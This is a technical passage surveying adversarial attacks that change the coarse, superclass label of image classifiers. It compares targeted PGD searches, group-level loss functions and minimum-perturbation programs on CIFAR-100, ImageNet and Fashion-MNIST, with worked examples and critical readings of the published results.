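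The extra work paid off. At 8/255 and 20 steps, untargeted PGD left an ordinarily trained ResNet50 with 24.9 per cent coarse accuracy, and the repeated targeted attack left it with none. With adversarial training the figure fell from 37.8 to 24.6 per cent, and with TRADES from 41.5 to 30.0 per cent. Giving the untargeted attack more time did not close the gap. Ten times as many steps took the adversarially trained network only from 37.8 to 37.0 per cent, so what held the attack back was its objective. (For a budget of 4/255 the paper prints the same untargeted results for these networks, to the second decimal, which is almost certainly a copying error. The runs with 50 to 200 steps support the figures for 8/255.)

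These accuracies also cast some doubt on Ma and colleagues' count of within-group errors. They report that 37 per cent of the errors untargeted PGD caused on the ordinary CIFAR-100 network stayed within the group, compared with 39 per cent on the adversarially trained network. The fine and coarse accuracies imply only about 25 and 21 per cent. These lower figures are still five to six times chance, so the errors still tend towards similar classes. Perhaps the two sets of figures come from different networks, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

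The success test in step 4 is stricter than necessary. If the attacker aims at "minivan" and the classifier labels the picture "pickup truck", the coarse label has changed, but the algorithm records a failure and moves on to the next target. It also checks only after the last step, so it misses cases where the label left the original coarse group at an earlier step and then returned. Both choices make the attack look slightly weaker than it is.

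Ma and colleagues call this a "worst-case" attack, which invites confusion with an older usage. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three ways of choosing the target:

- In the average case, the attacker picks a wrong class at random.
- In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports the easiest.
- In the worst case, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports the hardest.

Ma and colleagues need only one success among all their targets, so the easiest target decides the outcome. This is close to Carlini and Wagner's best case, restricted to classes outside the group. The attack's name may reflect the defender's point of view, from which this case is the worst. Ma and colleagues stop at the first class that works, whereas Carlini and Wagner try every class to find the easiest, but this makes no difference to whether some target lies within a fixed budget. The least-likely-class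 attack resembles Carlini and Wagner's worst case, because it targets a class that is probably among the hardest.

Trying every class gets expensive as their number grows. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner themselves sampled 100 targets instead of trying all of them.

### Sorting the targets and stopping early

Kumano and colleagues reduce the computation the repeated attack needs. They sort the classes outside the group by their logits on the unaltered picture and attack the highest first, because a class with a higher logit is usually easier to reach. For the toy classifier, minivan comes before speed sign. They also let the attacker give up after the first $k$ targets.

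They compared these versions on two adversarially trained networks. The CIFAR-100 test used the twenty standard groups, and the ImageNet test used 5,000 images and 558 groups. Each entry in the table gives the coarse accuracy after the attack and the run time on one A100 GPU. All targeted runs in the table used cross-entropy loss.

| Targets tried | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sorted | 28.2% (1 min) | 27.5% (2 min) |
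| 3, sorted | 26.1% (4 min) | 22.5% (6 min) |
| 5, sorted | 25.7% (7 min) | 21.9% (9 min) |
| All, sorted | 25.4% (138 min) | 20.6% (1,530 min) |
| All, unsorted | 25.4% (170 min) | 20.6% (2,030 min) |

Sorting alone saves only a fifth to a quarter of the time, because it only helps the attacker reach a successful target sooner. About a quarter of the CIFAR-100 pictures resist every target. The attacker has to run all 95 attacks on each of these pictures whatever the order, and this takes up most of the time.

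Limiting the number of targets saves far more time, because it caps the work done on those pictures. On CIFAR-100, stopping after five targets instead of 95 cuts the time by a factor of twenty and reduces attack strength by 0.3 percentage points. On ImageNet, the limit cuts the time from more than 25 hours to nine minutes and reduces attack strength by 1.3 points. Kumano and colleagues advise against making the full search a standard test, because they think few research groups could run it repeatedly.

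Similar shortcuts already existed for fine classes. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) describes an attack that targets a different wrong class at each restart, and suggests keeping only the top-ranked classes when there are too many. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, limits its targeted attacks to nine classes. Neither method uses the coarse groups to choose targets. On CIFAR-100, up to four of the nine targets could be in the true group, and reaching one of them would not change the coarse label.

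### One attack on the whole group

Kumano and colleagues also built 15 attacks that need only one run per picture. These attacks use the group in their loss. Here $S$ is the true group $S(y)$, $z_{\text{in}}$ is the largest logit in it, and $z_{\text{out}}$ is the largest logit outside it. A good loss should rise as $z_{\text{out}}$ approaches $z_{\text{in}}$.

PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which the chain rule splits into one part per class:

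$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} \, \nabla_x z_k$$

The attack pushes class $k$'s logit down if the derivative $\partial L / \partial z_k$ is negative and up if it is positive. For a coarse attack, every class in $S$ should have a negative derivative, or at least none should have a large positive one.

#### Why adding up cross-entropies fails

An untargeted attack increases the cross-entropy of the true class, so the obvious generalisation is to increase the cross-entropies of all the classes in the group together:

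$$L_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{i \in S} \ln p_i = -\sum_{i \in S} z_i + |S| \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of classes in the group. The second form follows from the definition of softmax. Differentiating it with respect to the logit of a class $k$ in the group gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{sum}}}{\partial z_k} = -1 + |S| \, p_k$$

For a five-class CIFAR-100 group in which the true class has a probability of 0.9, the derivative for that class is $-1 + 5 \times 0.9 = 3.5$. Because this is positive, the attack raises the class it is supposed to suppress. If another class in the group has a probability of 0.02, its derivative is $-0.9$, so the attack lowers it. The attack raises any class in the group whose probability is above $1/|S|$, which is 0.2 for a group of five. When a network classifies an image correctly and with reasonable confidence, the true class's probability is nearly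 always above that threshold.

The toy classifier behaves the same way with only two cat classes. Persian has probability 0.72 and a derivative of about $+0.44$, and Siamese has probability 0.26 and a derivative of about $-0.47$. The attack makes the picture look more like a Persian and less like a Siamese.

Kumano and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between the terms of the sum. The cross-entropy term for Siamese increases when any other class becomes more likely, including Persian cat. An attacker can also make the sum as large as desired by driving only the Siamese probability $p$ toward zero, since $-\ln p$ then grows without limit, while the network still assigns nearly all its probability to Persian cat.

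#### The total probability of the group

The conflict disappears if the attacker adds the probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards. Let $P$ be the total probability of the group:

$$L_{\text{group}} = -\ln P, \qquad P = \sum_{i \in S} p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{group}}}{\partial z_k} = -p_k \, \frac{1-P}{P} \quad \text{for } k \in S$$

The derivative is now negative for every class in the group, and its magnitude is largest for the classes with the highest probability. Moving probability from one cat class to another leaves $P$ unchanged, so it doesn't help the attacker.

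The weakness of this loss is the factor $1 - P$. As the network assigns more of its probability to cats of any kind, $P$ approaches 1 and all the derivatives shrink towards zero. In the toy classifier, $P$ is 0.982 and the derivative for the Persian cat is $-0.013$. With ordinary cross-entropy on the Persian cat alone, it would be $-0.28$, about twenty times larger in magnitude. The group's total probability is never smaller than that of its most likely member, so the derivatives of this loss shrink at least as early as those of ordinary cross-entropy.

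PGD in the l-infinity norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient would not matter by itself. But once the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, the gradient is exactly zero and has no sign. Croce and Hein demonstrated this with ordinary cross-entropy on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD failed. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which changes none of the predictions, the attack worked.

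Kumano and colleagues also tried adding the logits within each group and applying softmax to the sums, but this version fades even faster. For the toy classifier's groups of cats, vehicles and signs, the summed logits are 9, 1 and 0, and the probability of "cats" rises to 0.9995. Similar classes tend to have positive logits for the same picture, so the true group's sum is typically larger than the true class's logit alone.

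A targeted attack with cross-entropy avoids this problem because it increases $\ln p_t$ for a class $t$ that starts with a very low probability, so the derivative with respect to $z_t$, $1 - p_t$, starts close to its maximum of 1. This probably explains why the sorted attack works well with cross-entropy while many single-run attacks do not.

#### Margin losses

A margin loss compares logits directly. Carlini and Wagner introduced the version for fine classes, and replacing the true class with the strongest class in the group gives the coarse version:

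$$L_{\text{max}} = -z_{\text{in}} + z_{\text{out}}$$

The margin loss is the highest logit outside the original coarse group minus the highest logit inside it. Its derivative is $-1$ with respect to the highest logit inside the group and $+1$ with respect to the highest logit outside, however confident the network is. The loss is positive exactly when the coarse label has changed. For the toy classifier, it starts at $1 - 5 = -4$.

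At each step, though, this loss includes only the highest cat logit. Suppose a step lowers the Persian logit from 5 to 3.5. The Siamese logit, at 4, is now the highest, so the next step targets it instead, and the Persian logit may climb back. The attack can alternate between the two without moving the image much closer to the minivan class. Kumano and colleagues call this oscillation.

Two of their alternatives include all the cats in every step. The simpler one adds up the logits of the group:

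$$L_{\text{sum-margin}} = -\sum_{i \in S} z_i + z_{\text{out}}$$

This avoids the oscillation but gives every class in the group the same derivative of $-1$. The attacker therefore puts as much weight on lowering the logit of a cat class that already had no chance of being predicted as on lowering that of the leading one. The learnable filters were trained with nearly the same loss, but it counted only positive logits, so lowering a logit that was already negative did not change the loss. Kumano and colleagues did not test that variant.

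LogSumExp is a smooth substitute for the maximum:

$$L_{\text{LSE}} = -\ln \sum_{i \in S} e^{z_i} + z_{\text{out}}$$

The loss's derivative with respect to the logit of a class in the group is minus that class's share of the sum, $e^{z_k} / \sum_{i \in S} e^{z_i}$. This is $-0.73$ for the Persian cat and $-0.27$ for the Siamese, so the attack works mostly on lowering the leading class's logit but also on lowering its closest rival's. The logarithm of the sum always lies between $z_{\text{in}}$ and $z_{\text{in}} + \ln |S|$, so a positive loss guarantees that the coarse label has changed, though the label can also change while the loss is still slightly negative.

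The last variant that matters multiplies each logit by its probability:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -\sum_{i \in S} p_i z_i + p_{\text{out}} z_{\text{out}}$$

where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability of the strongest class outside the group. None of these losses tries to raise more than one class outside, because the attacker needs only one to win and pushing up several would waste part of the budget.

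### How the attacks compare

Kumano and colleagues used convolutional networks, WideResNet-40-10 for CIFAR-100 and WideResNet-50-2 for ImageNet. For each dataset, they attacked one network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The adversarial training for CIFAR-100 used attacks on fine classes, so that network was not specifically trained to resist attacks on coarse classes. Except where they varied the number of steps, they ran each attack for 100 PGD steps from a random start within the l-infinity budget of 8/255.

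Every attack, including the ordinary untargeted ones, stopped as soon as the coarse label changed. An untargeted attack that had changed the label from Persian cat to Siamese therefore continued, and it counted as a success if the label later changed to something other than a cat. This rule favors the untargeted attacks, which would normally have stopped at Siamese. The table gives the coarse accuracy under the strongest attack of each kind.

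| Attack | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 76.5% | 81.7% | 64.2% |
| Untargeted | 26.5% | 43.1% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Coarse, one run | 0.0% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 21.7% |
| Coarse, all targets | 0.0% | 25.4% | 0.0% | 20.6% |

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, the untargeted attack changed the coarse label of 33% of images, and the best single-run coarse attack changed 50%. This agrees well with Ma and colleagues' result on a different network. The gap is much smaller on the adversarially trained ImageNet network, at 4.4 percentage points. The 558 coarse groups used for ImageNet contain only 1.79 classes on average, so an attack that changes the class often changes the coarse label too.

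The single run comes within about one point of the full search and takes about one minute on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet. The sorted attack can match it with three targets, but needs about four minutes on CIFAR-100 and five on ImageNet. The single run is probably more efficient partly because it reselects the strongest outside class at every step, whereas a sorted attack keeps a target chosen from the original picture. The untargeted attack took two minutes on CIFAR-100, longer than the coarse attack, because more of its pictures never left the group and ran for all 100 steps.

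The full search is not the strongest attack possible either. Kumano and colleagues ran it only with cross-entropy, but on ImageNet a margin loss was more effective when there were few targets. With one target, a loss based on the margin between probabilities reduced coarse accuracy to 23.1 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for cross-entropy. A full search with that loss might well reduce it below 20.6 per cent.

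### Which loss works best

The next table ranks the single-run losses by their results on the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network. Lower coarse accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | After 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted margin | 55.4% | 26.3% |
| Total group probability | 52.6% | 27.1% |
| LogSumExp margin | 51.2% | 27.8% |
| Max margin | 51.8% | 28.2% |
| Summed margin | 57.4% | 35.4% |
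| Cross-entropy on summed logits | 62.4% | 49.6% |
| Summed cross-entropy | 73.2% | 72.1% |

Summed cross-entropy is as weak an attack loss as its derivative suggests. After 100 steps, it lowers coarse accuracy by only about four points, from 76.5 per cent without an attack. Even the ordinary network, which has no defence, keeps a coarse accuracy of 77.2 per cent under this attack.

The LogSumExp margin is the strongest after one step and the weighted margin after 100. At ten steps, a margin between the summed probabilities of the group and the highest probability outside it is slightly ahead, with 32.7 per cent. A defender who wants an attack that takes little compute to use during training would therefore choose a different loss from someone who wants a thorough test. Kumano and colleagues reason that a single step favours losses that lower many classes at once. The evidence for this is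 weak, since the max margin works on one class in the group and trails the LogSumExp margin by only 0.6 points.

Their account of oscillation also has mixed support. LogSumExp takes every class in the group into account at each step and should avoid oscillation, yet after 100 steps it beats the max margin by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and is 0.1 points worse on ImageNet. Results for the probability-weighted margin fit the account better, since using only the strongest class leaves 30.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 and summing over the group leaves 26.3 per cent. Oscillation may well weaken attacks, but how a loss weights the classes seems to matter at least as much. Kumano and colleagues leave the question of what makes a loss strong to future work.

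The evidence for the fading gradient is clearer. On the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, the total group probability loss leaves coarse accuracy at 6.6 per cent after 100 steps, while the max, summed and LogSumExp margin losses all reduce it to zero. Other losses that use only probabilities, apart from the conflicting cross-entropies, leave it between 5 and 11 per cent. On the adversarially trained network, the group probability loss is second best. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident in their predictions, so their probabilities probably round to 1 less often.

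This ranking may not carry over to other networks. Kumano and colleagues presented the work as a workshop poster at a 2022 machine learning conference, and the order at the top rests on two adversarially trained networks and differences of a point or two. Croce and Hein compared losses for fine classes on 43 defended networks and found that the margin loss was better than cross-entropy on average, but up to 21 points worse than their own loss on some networks. Their loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so it does not depend on the scale of the logits. None of the 15 coarse losses has this property built in.

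*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise reports that margin losses are the most reliable on average, but that cross-entropy sometimes beats them and no single loss is dependable. The attack it proposes switches between cross-entropy and a margin loss partway through the run, which lowered fine robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more than the single-loss attack did. Switching would also be easy to try with group probability and a coarse margin, which have different weaknesses, but Kumano and colleagues tested each loss only by itself.

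Some classifiers predict the coarse label first and then use it to predict the fine one. An attacker can target that coarse prediction directly, without combining fine classes in a loss. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) does this with relevance maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a label. The attack can switch its target to the nearest other coarse label at every step, and it stops once the coarse label has changed. A companion attack changes the fine label while keeping the coarse label the same.

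## What is the smallest perturbation that changes the coarse label?

The smallest perturbation that changes an image's coarse label is just large enough for some class outside the true group to score higher than every class inside it. Its size measures how robust the coarse label is. A fixed-budget attack shows only whether the label changes within that budget. With a budget of 8/255, the attack fails both on an image that needs a perturbation of 9/255 and on one that needs 90/255, so the result doesn't show which is more robust.

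For most neural networks, computing the exact minimum would take far too long, so researchers approximate it. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, because the minimum cannot be larger than a perturbation that works. Several published figures are probably well above the true minimum.

### The minimax program

In *Fooling the Big Picture in Classification Tasks*, Alkhouri and colleagues write the problem as a program, meaning a quantity to minimise and a condition to satisfy. In terms of logits, with $S$ as the group of the class that the network gives the unaltered picture, the program is

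$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{j \notin S} \, \min_{l \in S} \big( z_j(x+\delta) - z_l(x+\delta) \big) > 0$$

For each outside class $j$, the inner minimum selects the class in the group that $j$ trails by the most. The outer maximum then selects the outside class with the largest inner minimum. In the toy classifier, minivan trails Persian cat by 4 and Siamese cat by 3, so its inner minimum is $-4$. The speed sign trails them by 5 and 4, so its inner minimum is $-5$. The outer maximum is therefore $-4$, and the attack succeeds once this maximum rises above zero.

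Alkhouri and colleagues call this a minimax constraint and compare it to a two-player game. (Their classifier predicts the class with the lowest cost instead of the highest logit, so their maximum and minimum are swapped.) Each term is a difference between two logits, so the whole expression equals $z_{\text{out}} - z_{\text{in}}$, the max margin loss from the fixed-budget attacks. The longer form is useful because it shows how to split the problem up.

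Let $F_j$ be the set of pictures in which outside class $j$ beats the whole group:

$$F_j = \{\, x' : z_j(x') > z_l(x') \text{ for every } l \in S \,\}$$

A picture is in the minivan's set only if minivan scores higher than Persian cat, Siamese cat and every other cat class. The attacker needs to reach only one of these sets, so the pictures that count as successes form the union of all the $F_j$. This union can have gaps, so a picture halfway between one labelled "minivan" and one labelled "speed sign" may be labelled "Persian cat". An algorithm that improves a perturbation in small steps can therefore settle on one outside class and miss a closer one in a different direction.

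The attacker can instead find the smallest perturbation for each outside class separately and keep the smallest one. Alkhouri and colleagues prove that this gives the true minimum if the attacker solves each problem exactly. The smallest perturbation overall must put some outside class $j$ ahead of the group, so it is a candidate in the problem for that $j$, and the solution to that problem cannot be larger.

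These separate problems are slightly easier than ordinary targeted attacks. A targeted attack with "minivan" as its target must make minivan score higher than every other class, including speed sign. Here minivan only has to score higher than the cat classes, because if speed sign scores higher still, the image is still classified as something other than a cat. The smallest perturbation over all non-cat classes is the same under both requirements.

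### A worked example

Consider a classifier with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three classes with the scores

$$A = x_1, \qquad B = 0.5\,x_1 + x_2, \qquad C = -x_1$$

$A$ and $B$ form one group, and $C$ is outside it. At the point $(2, 0.5)$ the scores are 2, 1.5 and $-2$, so the classifier returns $A$. The table lists four places an attacker might move the point. A tie for the highest score marks a boundary, and a tiny further step changes the classifier's output.

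| Move to | Distance | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 0.9) | 0.447 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −1.8 | $A$ and $B$ tie |
| (0.385, −0.577) | 1.941 | 0.385 | −0.385 | −0.385 | $A$ still wins |
| (0, 0.5) | 2.000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $B$ wins |
| (0, 0) | 2.062 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three tie |

The nearest untargeted error is at distance 0.447, where $B$ ties with $A$, but this error is within the group. An attacker can't leave the group just by finding the nearest point where $C$ ties with $A$ or the nearest point where $C$ ties with $B$, because the other member of the group leads at each point. The nearest tie between $C$ and $A$ is 2.0 away, and $B$ overtakes $A$ on the way there. The nearest tie between $C$ and $B$ is 1.941 away, where $A$ still leads.

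$C$ has to match the scores of both classes at once. The nearest point where it does is $(0, 0)$, where the two boundaries meet, at a distance of $\sqrt{2^2 + 0.5^2} = 2.062$. This coarse minimum is 4.6 times the untargeted one. An attacker who considered only the leading class would have calculated a minimum of 2.0, which is too small to change the coarse label.

### From a straight-line classifier to a network

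The scores in the example change at a constant rate, which makes the boundaries straight. The logits of a neural network do not behave so simply, so Alkhouri and colleagues approximate each one by its slope at the original picture:

$$z_i(x+\delta) \approx z_i(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla z_i(x)$$

The conditions for outside class $j$ then become

$$\delta \cdot (\nabla z_j - \nabla z_l) \ge z_l - z_j + c \quad \text{for every } l \in S$$

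where all the logits and gradients come from the unaltered picture. Each condition cuts the space of perturbations with a flat boundary, as in the example, and what remains is a convex region, one without gaps or dents. Standard solvers find the smallest perturbation in such a region reliably. If the group contains only one class and $c$ is zero, the size of the answer matches the earlier formula for the distance to a class boundary, with pixel gradients in place of templates.

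In theory $c$ is a tiny positive number that turns a tie into a win, but in the main experiments on images it is 10. The approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows, so a perturbation that is only just large enough according to the approximation often fails on the real network. Alkhouri and colleagues chose 10 as a compromise between success and visibility. In the toy classifier, minivan would have to gain 14 points on Persian cat instead of 4. Logits in a real network may be on a larger scale, but with such a margin the program is set up to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label by a wide margin, rather than the smallest that changes it at all.

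### Shortcuts

The exhaustive method solves one program for every outside class and checks each result on the real network. This takes a long time when there are many classes. Alkhouri and colleagues propose three cheaper methods, all of which rank the outside classes by their logits on the unaltered picture:

- The nearest-label method solves one program, for the highest-ranked outside class.
- The reduced search tries the $Q$ highest-ranked classes one at a time. Before it starts, it runs an ordinary untargeted attack and keeps the result if that happens to change the coarse label with a small enough perturbation. It also stops as soon as one of its own results is small enough.
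- The reduced-set method takes the same $Q$ classes but puts the conditions for all of them into a single program.

Imposing all the conditions together forces every one of the $Q$ classes to overtake the whole group, when the attacker needs only one to do so. The program therefore searches the intersection of several of the sets $F_j$ when it should search their union. Alkhouri and colleagues prove that the perturbation it finds can never be smaller than the one found by the nearest-label method.

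Adding a fourth class to the worked example shows the difference. Class $D$ is outside the group and has score $4x_2 - 5$. At $(2, 0.5)$ its score is $-3$, which ranks it below $C$. But its score rises quickly with $x_2$, so a move of 1.480 is enough for it to overtake both $A$ and $B$.

| Method | Class that must overtake $A$ and $B$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | $C$ or $D$ | 1.480 |
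| Nearest-label | $C$ | 2.062 |
| Reduced-set, $Q=2$ | $C$ and $D$ | 3.162 |

The same classifier also has the kind of gap described above. It labels $(-1, 0)$ as $C$ and $(2, 3)$ as $D$, but it labels their midpoint, $(0.5, 1.5)$, as $B$.

The nearest-label method fails here because it accounts for each class's gap to the leading class but not for how quickly a perturbation can close that gap. Dividing each gap by the length of the corresponding gradient, as DeepFool does, would rank $D$ first. Ranking by the network's confidence alone is nevertheless common. AutoAttack chooses its target classes this way, according to *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024).

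Alkhouri and colleagues solve the programs with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The solver gives each condition a slack, the amount by which the perturbation more than satisfies it, and a multiplier, a weight that grows while the condition fails. In each round, it uses a formula to compute the best perturbation for the current slacks and multipliers, resets any negative slack to zero, and updates the multipliers. One version runs for a fixed number of rounds. Another tests the perturbation on the real network after every round and stops once the coarse label has changed and the perturbation is small enough.

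The preparation the paper describes for each picture takes time proportional to the cube of the number of pixel values. The pictures in the experiments have 784 values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 192 times as many.

### Results on Fashion-MNIST

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Alkhouri and colleagues put T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts into one group and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots into another. Trousers, dresses and bags each have their own group. The small convolutional network assigned the right fine class to 90.1 per cent of unaltered test pictures and the right coarse label to 97.3 per cent.

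To test the ranking, they ran the exhaustive method on 1,000 pictures and noted which outside class gave the smallest perturbation. It was the highest-ranked class in 788 cases, the second or third in 176, and a lower one in 36. So the highest-ranked class is usually the best target, at least according to the linear approximation, which determined the smallest perturbation in every case. Each picture had only six to nine outside classes. The ranking may miss the best target more often when there are hundreds, as Kumano and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest.

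The next table compares the methods for $Q = 3$. Relative perturbation is the l-2 norm of the change divided by the l-2 norm of the original image. The success rate is the share of the network's coarse accuracy that the attack removes. The first three columns of results come from the fixed-length solver, and the last comes from the version that stops early.

| Method | Success | Relative perturbation | Run time | Relative perturbation, early stopping |
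|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 96.2% | 16.1% | 427 s | 12.3% |
| Reduced search | 95.6% | 13.0% | 71 s | 11.0% |
| Nearest-label | 90.1% | 16.0% | 69 s | 12.5% |
| Reduced-set | 90.1% | 24.9% | 73 s | 21.6% |

The reduced-set method needs by far the largest perturbations, as the theory predicts. Alkhouri and colleagues write that the exhaustive method always does best, but in their table the reduced search needs smaller perturbations than the exhaustive method. If the exhaustive method found true minima, no other method could need smaller perturbations on the same pictures.

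The margin of 10 is probably the reason. The reduced search begins with an ordinary untargeted attack, which has no such margin and sometimes changes the coarse label with a smaller perturbation. Early stopping also suggests that the margin matters, since it cuts the exhaustive method's average from 16.1 to 12.3 per cent without lowering its success rate. A comparison with CVXPY, a general-purpose solver, supports the same explanation. CVXPY returned an average of 18.4 per cent for the exhaustive method, but each program has exactly one solution, so the two solvers would have given the same result if both had reached it. ADMM ran for only ten rounds and probably stopped short of the full margin, which made its perturbations smaller.

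### Comparison with ordinary attacks

Alkhouri and colleagues also compared coarse attacks with two untargeted ones. The first, MI-FGSM, resembles PGD, but each step also keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. The second is an l-2 version of PGD in which the allowed perturbation grows during the attack. The last row shows an earlier method of theirs that uses existing targeted attacks to move the image out of its group.

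| Attack | Coarse accuracy left | Relative perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, untargeted | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| PGD, untargeted | 59.9% | 7.2% |
| Reduced search | 4.1% | 13.1% |
| Earlier targeted method | 0.3% | 18.1% |

The reduced search changed 95.8 per cent of the coarse labels and MI-FGSM changed 42 per cent, but the reduced search used perturbations twice as large. MI-FGSM could change every pixel value by up to 0.3, and ten steps in a constant direction would normally have produced a far larger change than 6.4 per cent. It probably stopped as soon as the fine label was wrong. Letting it continue would have changed more coarse labels, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

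MI-FGSM made every fine label wrong, but more than half of its errors stayed inside the correct coarse group. If it had picked wrong classes at random, about 20 per cent would have. Untargeted attacks on CIFAR and ImageNet also tend to produce classes similar to the correct one.

The paper's other experiment, on signal detection, gives a fairer comparison. A detector receives a noisy signal that has passed through an unknown channel and has to decide which of 15 known sequences was sent. The sequences form four groups, which are the coarse labels. The nearest-label method, a coarse attack, changed 99.1 per cent of the coarse labels with a relative perturbation of 12.3 per cent. An ordinary untargeted attack changed 54.8 per cent with a relative perturbation of 13.5 per cent. The fixed-budget results of Kumano and colleagues show the same advantage for coarse attacks on images.

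Alkhouri and colleagues conclude that classifiers with coarse labels are "inherently more robust" than those without. But both results in such a comparison can come from the same network. Changing the coarse label takes a larger perturbation because it is a stricter criterion for a successful attack, so only the size of the gap is informative about the network. For Fashion-MNIST, the coarse perturbation appears to be about twice as large, but the margin of 10 inflates the coarse figure, and the untargeted attacks do not find exact minima either.

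### Raising the budget until the label changes

A fixed-budget attack can also estimate the smallest perturbation if the attacker starts with a small budget and raises it until the attack works. Alkhouri and colleagues do this in *A Non-Targeted Attack Approach for the Coarse Misclassification Problem* (2023). They use the group loss, which is based on the total probability of the true group. Kumano and colleagues had tested this loss under fixed budgets in 2022.

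For each picture the method works as follows:

1. Raise the budget $\epsilon$ by 0.01.
2. Change every pixel value by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
3. Compute the gradient of the group loss at this point, and move every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has changed by more than $\epsilon$.
5. Stop if the coarse label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 1.

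The paper writes the optimisation problem as minimising the loss, but this must be a mistake, because the update in step 3 increases it. The method is fast because it needs only one gradient for each budget. That gradient involves every class in the group, which Alkhouri and colleagues count as one extra gradient computation for each class besides the true one. However, standard software can differentiate the total over the group in a single backward pass through the network, so the extra computation need not grow much with the group's size.

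Again on Fashion-MNIST, they compared the method with an exhaustive search that raises the budget separately for each outside target. The ranges below cover the averages for six groupings.

| Method | Average l-infinity perturbation | Run time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, any error | 0.023 | 0.014 s |
| Group loss | 0.031–0.057 | 0.03–0.06 s |
| Exhaustive targeted search | 0.043–0.15 | 1.6–2.1 s |

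The group loss is at least thirty times faster than the exhaustive search and needs less perturbation for every grouping, in one case less than a third as much. The speed is expected, but the smaller perturbations are surprising because an exact exhaustive search would always find one at least as small. For example, if the group loss turns a T-shirt into a sneaker with a change of 0.05, an exact search for the smallest perturbation to "sneaker" would find one of 0.05 or less.

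So the targeted attacks inside the exhaustive search must have missed perturbations that would have worked. One probable reason is that a search targeting "sneaker" keeps raising the budget until the network returns that label, even if it has already classified the image as a bag. Large single steps also follow the gradient in a straight line and cannot change direction. The experiment shows that the group loss is a better choice than this particular search, but it doesn't show that coarse minima are as small as the new figures.

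Those figures are also upper bounds. The budget rises in increments of 0.01, which is large relative to an average of 0.03, and an attack that takes several smaller steps within each budget might succeed at a lower one.

### Better solvers for the separate problems

Minimum-distance attacks on fine classes have improved since *Fooling the Big Picture*, and one of them could replace the linear programs in the exhaustive method. In *JMA*, Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a targeted attack that searches for the smallest l-2 perturbation and corrects its linear approximation as it goes.

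JMA begins with the Jacobian $J$, the table of the derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel value. To a first approximation, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by $d = J\delta$. Many perturbations produce the same $d$, and the smallest of them is

$$\delta(d) = J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} d$$

The attack then looks for the $d$ that puts the target $t$ ahead of all its rivals at the lowest cost in pixels. Tondi and colleagues show that this reduces to finding one non-negative weight $\lambda_l$ for each rival class $l$, and that the final perturbation is

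$$\delta^* = \sum_{l} \lambda_l \, (\nabla z_t - \nabla z_l)$$

A rival class gets a weight of zero if getting past it takes no extra push. In the three-class example with target $C$, both $A$ and $B$ require a push, so their weights are positive, at 0.625 for $A$ and 0.5 for $B$. The gradients of $C - A$ and $C - B$ are $(-2, 0)$ and $(-1.5, -1)$, so their weighted sum is $(-2, -0.5)$, which moves the point from $(2, 0.5)$ to the corner at $(0, 0)$.

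If the perturbation fails on the real network, JMA takes a small step in its direction and computes the Jacobian again. If it works, the attack searches between the original and the altered picture for a smaller change that still reaches the target. This handles approximation errors better than a fixed margin of 10, because it adds extra perturbation only to pictures that need it.

An attacker could use JMA unchanged by running it on each class outside the image's true coarse group and keeping the smallest perturbation. A version made for coarse attacks would only require the target to outscore the classes inside that group. On CIFAR-100, that would leave five weights to find instead of 99. Tondi and colleagues did not test either version on coarse labels.

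Their results on ordinary classifiers are mixed for this purpose. On German traffic signs, JMA reached its target more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack and in far fewer iterations, but with a larger average distortion. They attribute the larger distortion to JMA's tendency to alter all the outputs, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack mainly raises the target output. Part of the gap may also come from the pictures on which only JMA succeeded, which were probably harder. On a vision transformer with 2,000 ImageNet classes, JMA succeeded on every picture they tried.

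JMA has a clearer advantage where a decision depends on several outputs at once. Tondi and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks that represent each class by a string of bits instead of a single output. JMA reached its target on every image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack did so on 49 per cent. A coarse attack also has to overtake several classes at once, so it may benefit from JMA too. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller perturbation would give a safer estimate of the coarse minimum than relying on either alone.

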